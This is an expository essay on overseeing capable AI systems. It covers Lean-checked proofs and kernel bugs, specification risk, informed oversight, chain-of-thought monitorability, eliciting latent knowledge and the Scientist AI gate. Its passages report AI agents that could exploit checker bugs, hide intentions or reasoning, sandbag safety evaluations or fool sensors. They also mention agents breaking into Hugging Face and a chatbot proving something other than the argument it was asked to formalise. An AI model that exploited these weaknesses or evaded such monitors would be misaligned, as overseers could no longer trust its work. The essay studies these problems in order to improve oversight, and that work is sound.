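Computer-checked mathematics satisfies these conditions better than almost any other work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero only at points with real part 1/2, apart from a known family of exceptions. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports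 Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, took one day to certify the proof. They could do this without reading it because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step applies a fixed rule to results that the proof has already established. For example, from "A" and "A implies B", a step may conclude "B". To check that step, the computer needs only the rule and the two earlier results. If every step is valid, the conclusion follows, however long the proof is. The check is the same even if the author is a far better mathematician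 than the people checking the work, or is trying to deceive them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds using 64 processor threads. That is a short time for one famous theorem, but checking a million proofs of this size during training would occupy the same hardware for about six years.

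Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that its theorem statements were identical to the original's and that six checkers accepted it. The shorter proof establishes the same theorems, but it is easier to study and takes less space to store. People still have much to do before they understand it. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

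Writing such certificates used to be the laborious part. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

All of this relies on the checker being correct. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Kumar had made the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug that left part of a definition unchecked. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it.

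Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel, and compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives more weight to independent checking. A false proof passed both the kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, but the copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Independent checkers therefore make cheating harder, but an agent trained to get its proofs accepted would be rewarded for finding faults in both the kernel and the checker.

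In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He still addressed the concern by supervising Claude as it built con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche took just over three minutes on the Riemann hypothesis. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura warns that bugs in the software that compiles and runs the checker could still make it go wrong. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

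### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A valid proof establishes the exact statement in the code, so somebody has to confirm that it is the one people care about. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage.

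A small slip can make a formal statement false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof.

The experts who wrote Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis made a similar mistake. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report that the first version they announced did not exclude s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the real hypothesis is true. Loeffler and Stoll also warn that an AI system might "prove" a misstatement that is easier than the real problem.

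By November 2026, experts had corrected and carefully vetted the two-line Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and the Mathlib definitions it relies on. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the certifiers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to judge only the two lines and the definitions behind them.

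Other statements are much harder to read. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, present 43.1 million lines of code that prove one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Buzzard estimates that the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important definitions. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the classification false. But it relies on expert judgment about which mistakes are likely, and Lean's kernel doesn't check that judgment.

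A certificate may also cover less than the work it comes with. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code covered the main theorem.

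Even when the theorem in Lean matches the written one, its proof may not match the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with an incorrect proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors instead and returned a valid proof, so the successful check did not test the argument they had supplied. They also found an estimate in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the Lean code. They conclude that the code does not verify the paper's reasoning, but they do not say that the paper is wrong. An agent rewarded whenever Lean accepts its code has no incentive to make its written explanation correct.

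Most software has no short, complete statement of what the user wants. Suppose a developer specifies that an archive importer must save every file under the name given in the archive, with its contents intact. A formal proof could show that an AI agent's patch does this for every possible archive, which no set of tests could establish. But if a crafted archive names a location outside the import folder, then under the specification, the importer must save the file there. The program is unsafe despite the valid proof, because the developer forgot to restrict where files may go. A reviewer can show that a specification is incomplete by finding one missing requirement, but has no short proof that it includes everything the user needs.

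Con-leche itself had a milder problem of this kind. It has been proven never to accept a false proof, but a program that rejected every proof would also meet that specification. Sutherland found that the copy of con-leche shipped with Lean gave no verdict on the Riemann hypothesis proof because it did not support one type of definition the proof used. This did not violate the guarantee, but Sutherland needed a newer version to get an answer.

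## Can the overseer find out what the agent knew?

Essays, plans and most patches come with no proof of how good they are, so the overseer has to judge them using its own knowledge. It would judge much better if it also knew everything relevant that the agent knew. It could try to get this knowledge by inspecting the computation that produced the action, or the developers could train the agent to explain itself.

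Inspection looks possible because developers can record every number a neural network computes. According to Arbital, an overseer that sees the agent's thought processes can use all the agent's information, but it must first understand something about how the agent's mind is organised. In the plagiarism example, the fact that an essay comes from a particular book may be spread over millions of recorded numbers, none of them labelled with the book's title.

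The developers could train a second AI system to read the record and explain it, but this explainer would face the same opaque computation as the overseer. It would have to discover how the agent represents books before it could report the copying. The agent's task is easier because it already used the information to write the essay and only has to put it into words.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports this argument. It describes language models trained to explain their own computations and those of other models. For all three types of explanation tested, a model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when they were more capable. Models often gained this ability to explain themselves only after the training.

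*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage. It tested whether an explanation of one model's answer helped another model predict what the first would do. The first model's own explanations helped more than those from unrelated models that had given the same answer. This held even for Gemma 3, the only family tested that does not write out its reasoning before answering.

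Other evidence suggests that the advantage is limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting AI systems, cites a finding that models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) no better than they predicted other models'. Some apparent self-knowledge may therefore be general reasoning about how such models behave. In all these experiments, researchers could compare the answers with a known fact or a measurement, but an overseer who has never heard of the copied book has nothing to compare the agent's explanation with.

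### Paying the agent to explain

An agent that can explain its action still needs a reason to do so. Christiano considered training the agent to produce an action y together with an explanation z, so as to maximise

B(y, z) + λ · Info(y, z).

Here B is the overseer's evaluation of the action after reading the explanation, Info measures how much the overseer learns from the explanation, and λ is the weight given to that information.

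Suppose a user asks for an original essay. The agent can write one, rework someone else's and name the source, or rework someone else's without naming the source. The totals below use made-up scores.

| Essay | B | Info | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Derivative, source hidden | 0.8 | 0 | **0.80** | **0.80** | 0.80 |
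| Derivative, source named | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | **1.20** |

When λ is small, the agent scores highest by hiding the source. Once λ exceeds 0.6, naming it scores higher than hiding it, but by then a derivative essay with a named source also scores higher than an original essay, where there is little to disclose. The original essay never scores highest at any λ. With a large λ, the overseer at least learns that the essay is derivative, but training still teaches the agent to write derivative essays.

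Some cases have a λ that works. If the original essay had an Info score of 0.5, it would win at any λ between 0.2 and 1. But to choose λ, the overseer would need to know how good the essay looks with its source hidden and how much there is to reveal, and both vary from task to task.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes an overseer that remembers earlier explanations. It scores each action using what it learned from them, then reads the new explanation and rewards it only for information the overseer could not already have worked out. With λ = 0.5, the first time the agent reworks an essay and names the source, it earns 0.8 for the essay and 0.5 for the explanation, a total of 1.3. If the agent repeats this, the overseer recognises the essay and the total falls to 0.2, while an original essay still earns at least 0.7. Each submission is a separate training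 episode, so the agent has no incentive to do badly in one to earn more in another.

For this to work, an explanation has to help the overseer with more than one action. If the overseer learns only which book the agent copied, the agent can copy another and collect the reward again. But an overseer that learns the rule the agent used to disguise the text can reverse the rule and search for any copied book.

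Saunders gives three caveats. The agent earns the full reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. It may also be able to carry out a deception well before it can explain it, and until then nobody can detect that anything is wrong. The third caveat is that the method does nothing about deceptive actions whose explanations do not generalise. The scheme also rewards the agent for a bad action the first time, which is tolerable when the agent is writing an essay but not when its action does real damage.

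### An overseer that knows whatever the agent knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define the ideal these methods aim for. An overseer has "ascription universality" if it is better informed than any simpler computation, whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that computation.

We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it, but the agent may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly. Christiano therefore allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation. If a chess program is trying to win, its choice of move implies beliefs about which positions are good. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, one can say that the program knows the number is prime. The overseer has to compete with the beliefs that every such method ascribes to the agent.

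Competing cannot mean being more accurate about everything, because even a true fact can make some estimates worse. For example, seeing dark clouds raises a forecaster's estimate of the chance of rain, including on days that stay dry. Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party, such as a developer deciding whether to trust the overseer. Let 𝔼 stand for the developer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the agent. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

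𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The left side is the developer's best guess at X after learning the fact Φ about what the overseer and the agent believe. The right side is the developer's best guess at the overseer's estimate of X. If the two sides are always equal, nothing the developer could learn about the agent's beliefs would justify departing from the overseer's estimate. For example, if the developer learns that the overseer values a patch at 0.2 and the agent values it at 0.9, the developer's best guess under dominance is 0.2.

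A short argument shows why such an overseer would solve the informed oversight problem. Suppose the overseer rewards each action with its honest estimate 𝔼¹[U(x, y)], and the agent chooses y₁ over y₂ because y₁ earns more. Let X be the difference in true value, U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂), and let Φ be the fact that 𝔼¹[X] is greater than 0. Then

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ] > 0,

so the developer also expects y₁ to be the better action. The conclusion still holds if Φ includes the fact that the agent privately considers y₁ worse.

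Without dominance, that extra fact can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier three-patch example, the overseer valued an insecure patch at 0.9 and the agent knew it was worth 0.2. A developer who learned both numbers, and why they differed, would agree with the agent. An overseer that dominated the agent's beliefs would have known about the flaw and given the patch a low score. The argument also assumes that the agent always chooses the action with the highest reward, which training does not guarantee in unfamiliar situations.

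### What would the overseer have to work out?

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since some computations will always be more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of the computation, and hopes that the overseer needs only slightly more resources than the computation itself. To see whether this is plausible, he considers a simplified form of machine learning, in which a computation searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers many past questions, and then uses f to answer new ones.

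In the easiest case, f deduces its conclusions from facts about the situation and a few axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can make the same deductions on the past questions and check how well the axioms account for the known answers. Suppose the overseer first gives an axiom odds of 1 to 1,000, and the axiom makes each of 20 independent answers twice as likely. The odds then grow by a factor of 2²⁰, to about 1,000 to 1, so the overseer can trust the axiom and derive f's other conclusions itself.

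Modelling, where f simulates a physical situation and answers questions from the result, is harder. The overseer can confirm from past questions that the simulation is accurate, but that doesn't tell it everything the simulation implies. If f simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob, one could ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to f, though its data describe only atoms. The overseer has to search for a "bridging" hypothesis that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people, and can test each candidate by how many known facts it explains. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than finding the simulation.

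His hardest worked example is a forecaster, f, that reasons in an alien way. To estimate the chance that the stock market will rise today, f fills in a large matrix. Each row and its matching column stand for a proposition, and the entry where row i meets column j is the probability that propositions i and j are both true. This meaning constrains the entries. For instance, if i and j together imply k, then the entry for i and j cannot exceed the entry for i and k. Among all the matrices that meet the constraints, f picks the one with the largest determinant and reports a single entry as its forecast.

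The overseer can check the reported entry against what the market did. The other entries may also contain accurate beliefs, perhaps that a certain bank is about to fail, but the overseer can't tell from the matrix which row is about the bank. The overseer also can't count on finding an argument for why the method works, because such an argument might be harder to find than the method, much longer than it, or nonexistent. Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner would look for the simplest explanation of f's success. If one way of labelling the rows explains both why f obeys its constraints and why its forecasts come true, that labelling is probably right. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative" and worries most about opaque methods that simply work.

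### Objections to the definition

Dominance depends on whose viewpoint it is judged from. If the developer knows a fact, the overseer has to know it too. A commenter gave the example of a random number the developer has just thought of, which no overseer could know. Christiano would like a definition without this requirement, but he defends using a viewpoint. Developers worry about an AI system because they expect it might do harm, and an overseer that dominates the agent from their viewpoint removes that reason for worry. He accepts that this is weaker than knowing the agent will not trick the overseer. Users who disagree with the developers also might not be reassured, though the same is true of any product.

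The definition also leaves open which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable, which Christiano calls its biggest source of informality. His guideline is that the ascription should not itself do the hard work of finding the answer. For example, it would be unreasonable to say that a program that answers "yes" to every question knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Another commenter objected that nobody can deduce beliefs from outputs without assuming something about how rational the system is. Asked separately whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, Christiano replied that he does not assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. The overseer must dominate the beliefs that every reasonable method ascribes to the system. Adding arbitrary beliefs makes this no harder, since a belief is hard to compete with only if the computation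 did real work to make it accurate. This avoids choosing one set of beliefs, but it doesn't settle which assumptions about the system are reasonable.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raises a different problem in *Nuances with ascription universality*. If someone replaced a deceptive system with a lookup table of everything it would have said, the table would give the same harmful answers, but there would be no thinking behind them in which an overseer could find deceptive beliefs. Training could produce something similar, so the overseer would have to understand the training process as well as the finished agent. Christiano agrees that the training process is what matters. This makes the task much larger, since even perfect tools for reading a finished network would not be enough.

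No known system meets the definition. Christiano lists several practical candidates, including debates whose participants train alongside the agent and overseers with tools for reading the agent's internals. He thinks none is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. An overseer might also need far more computation than the agent to reverse-engineer it. Christiano answers that the overseer only has to learn the facts the agent knows and doesn't have to understand everything it does.

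### Does the agent's written reasoning show what it knew?

Many current agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The overseer can read this text without decoding the network's internal numbers. The agent writes it to solve the problem, so it has no particular reason to leave out bad news unless training penalises what it writes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions rather than change its behaviour.

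There is good evidence that the reasoning text is useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) scored several leading models on whether a person could follow their reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. The models did well on both. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said afterward that monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running.

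Readable reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this happens. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may use the text to support a computation that the text doesn't describe. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. Each needs its own test, and no leading developer reports tests for all three.

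Researchers can test for the first by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether the model acknowledges that the hint influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to models with publicly available weights and found that a monitor reading only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Reading the reasoning would catch those cases, but in 11.8% of all cases where the hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. These conditions favoured the overseer, because the researchers had planted the hint and knew what to look for. A dominating overseer would need to know every relevant fact, including those that nobody thought to test for.

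The newest models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had affected its answer. The monitor did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers. But when it relied on the reasoning alone, it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol itself at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing.

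Length does not explain everything. In one set of health questions, the testers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a justification that seemed independent of the change. Yet Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the change more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor.

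According to OpenAI, Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words. This seriously limits informed oversight, because an agent that has learned to recognise network attacks might block one without writing down how it identified the attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The company is investigating ways to monitor a model's internal activity, and training that makes reasoning easier to monitor without encouraging models to disguise it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explores such training.

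Reading the network directly does not yet solve the problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran two case studies across three reasoning models. In the first, on security vulnerabilities, they found evidence that the models represented the relevant information internally and that it influenced their behaviour. Yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even with access to the reference answer. In the second, a monitor could tell when an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Finding knowledge inside a model and using it for oversight are therefore separate problems.

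*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a research plan from the organisation Transluce, also proposes a separate explainer, but would train it on the results of a very large number of experiments on a network instead of asking it to interpret the network unaided. The explainer would turn each question into a short program. To find out whether a model deliberately does worse in safety evaluations, for instance, the program would give the model the same tasks with and without a notice that they are a safety evaluation, and compare the quality of its work. A person could run the program to check the explainer's answer. This would make many claims about an agent checkable, but someone would still have to know which question to ask.

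## Can a trusted predictor check an action by forecasting its results?

An overseer can sometimes judge whether an action's results would be good without understanding how the action works. Most patients can't follow a surgeon's plan, but they know they want to be able to walk afterwards. Checking by forecast relies on this. Before the agent acts, a trusted predictor forecasts the results, and the overseer approves or rewards the action based on the forecast. The overseer doesn't have to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, and training can continue before the real outcome is known.

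If the overseer can't tell whether the patch for the archive importer is safe, it can ask the predictor how likely it is that someone will break into the user's computer within a year, with and without the patch. If the forecasts are 5% with the patch and 0.1% without it, the overseer can reject the patch even if it hasn't thought of crafted archives.

An overseer can check an action with a trusted predictor if they can recognise the outcome that matters and the forecast covers it. The first condition fails for a philosophical essay, because a forecast that most readers will find it persuasive doesn't show that it is right. The second fails if the predictor forecasts only whether the importer will crash. This condition can also fail less noticeably, because predictors learn from records, such as camera footage. They therefore learn to forecast future records, which can look fine when the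 outcome is bad.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will record next. A reward model scores the predicted footage, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage scores highest.

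One plan might stop a robber at the door, while another might let the robber swap the diamond for a convincing fake and leave. The predictor can correctly forecast the footage for both plans, which shows what looks like a diamond on a pedestal. The owner therefore gives both plans the same score, and the search won't favor the one that protects the diamond.

More cameras would make the trick harder. Christiano and his co-authors favour many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

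"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using what the predictor has already worked out. Suppose it forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens. It must have represented the photograph somewhere in its computation to predict that footage. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without knowing how the trick worked. Getting such answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

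### Two reporters that give the same answers

The obvious method is to attach a reporter that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer and hope its answers stay honest in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if that model records what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the room. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

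| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The robber is stopped | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond on camera | No | No |
| The robber swaps in an obvious fake | No | No |
| The robber swaps in a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three situations reliably. On those, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores, so the data can't determine which one training will produce. Labeling mistakes make this worse, because if people label a perfect fake as the diamond, training rewards the human simulator for matching the label and penalizes the honest reporter.

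One idea for better training data, which might separate a truthful reporter from one that imitates a human observer, is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will get every such case right, and will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

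AI assistants could teach the operator more physics. But training a neural network may discover useful regularities far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. If so, the predictor will still forecast results better than the best-informed operator can.

Developers could also try to discourage the human simulator by penalising complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. For a large enough predictor, however, this penalty favours the simulator, because the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's model of the world moves further from ours, while the simulator stays the same size.

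A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But Christiano and his co-authors imagine a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera has been tampered with, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could learn to report what people will believe without working out whether the diamond is safe. They found no penalty that works in every case they could construct, though they didn't regard the problem as hopeless. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

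### What later work has achieved

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ambiguity exists. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation outside it. If the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

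One example is an agent that labels code as correct or incorrect. An engineer can judge all the training code, so every training label is right. Predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict are then equally good strategies, and they give different labels only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to detect. If the engineer instead makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

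The theorem shows that an agent can be dishonest even after perfect feedback, but it doesn't show how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings or otherwise favour honest agents over equally successful ones. In one respect the problem is harder than the theorem suggests, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world using the same variables, while the direct translator's hardest task is to connect two different descriptions.

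Experiments have concentrated on examining a network's internal numbers. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from them. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises an experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes of the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors and knew the correct answers. A probe trained only on cases that people can label is subject to the same ambiguity as the SmartVault reporter.

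Probes can also seem to find more than they do. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a model on where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own verdict scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5, so the model had worked out more than its verdict revealed. For paths too long for the model to follow silently, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the study concluded that essentially nothing was hidden. In the more usual setting, where the model writes out an answer, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes, so a successful probe there doesn't prove that the model has hidden knowledge.

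*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model which quality applies, so that it sees examples of how answers should change as evaluators improve. When using the model, developers would ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. But the training data would still contain no examples from an ideal evaluator, and the theorem allows an honest agent and a simulator to diverge outside that data.

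### Scientist AI

In the SmartVault story, the predictor has no goals. A real predictor might acquire some, and could then skew its forecasts to bring about outcomes favored by its goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI to avoid this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They suspect that current training methods create goals that nobody specified. A model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for its effects on the people who score it.

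Scientist AI is trained to estimate probabilities for statements. It starts from a prior P₀, which gives simpler explanations of the world more weight, and a fixed dataset D. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

the probability of statement y given the context x and everything in the data. Nobody can compute this exactly for statements about the whole world, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it.

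Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into facts and reports of what somebody said. It records measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts, and nearly everything else as reports. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025. The claim's truth is a separate, unobserved variable, and the predictor must assign it a probability as part of explaining why the society made the claim. A user can then ask how likely the claim is to be true or how likely people are to make it. An ordinary language model, trained to continue text, does not have this distinction built in.

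The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never favours a predictor because of the effects its forecasts would have. Training can penalise the predictor for assigning a future event a probability that differs from the posterior's, but never for causing an event that the developers dislike. Developers can't choose between saved versions of the model by watching how each performs in the world. If they later observe the effects of a forecast, they can add those observations only to the dataset for a new training run.

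This predictor can check another system's actions. An untrusted agent proposes an action, and separate, auditable code asks the predictor how likely a specified harm H would be if the action went ahead, and how likely it would be under a safe default, such as doing nothing. The code blocks the action if

logit Q(H | act) − logit Q(H | default) ≥ α,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is a threshold the developers choose. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% has a difference of about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block it. One that raises it from 0.1% to 0.2% has a difference of about 0.7 and would go ahead.

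### Would its forecasts be accurate?

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when Q matches the posterior on every question. If enough computation brings Q close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, then it becomes vanishingly rare for Q to be confident when the posterior isn't, such as when Q assigns a statement a probability above 95% and the posterior assigns it less than 90%. This result is proved, but the proof assumes convergence that a real training run would have to achieve, and the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

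The argument for honesty depends on what the statements come to mean inside the network. "The diamond is in the vault" has to mean that the diamond is there, not that observers would conclude it is. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the first meaning because one fact can explain many records at once, including footage, measurements and what different people say in different languages, while a distorted meaning would explain them less simply. They call this an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

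The assumption is weakest in the case that matters most for ELK. If a theft leaves no trace in any record, we can't tell from the records alone which meaning the predictor has learned. The predictor has to carry the meaning over from cases where thefts were discovered, as the direct translator does. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the 2025 version of Scientist AI. The papers therefore disagree about whether the preference for economical explanations is strong enough to select the honest meaning, and neither measures that.

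Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved ELK, since the network could contain knowledge that it cannot put into statements. In its summary of Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the hoped-for guarantee as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A gate that relies on such a system can still let a dangerous action through if the predictor's network contains knowledge of a danger that its stated probability leaves out.

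### The case that it would be safe

The safety argument concerns predictors that are still imperfect. Call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the gate would raise the chance of H by more than an agreed amount. Group all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every stage of training,

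probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The inequality is simple algebra, but whether the bound is low enough to be useful depends on whether C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that checks replies from a mental-health chatbot, which could gradually damage a hundred users. The predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 dangerous replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant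 training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors.

Real errors are seldom independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that encouraging dependence on a chatbot is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors had learned this, R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also accept, in an appendix, that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors lie along directions that the training objective hardly penalises. The size of R is therefore an empirical question, and they note that R and C can't be computed directly in practice.

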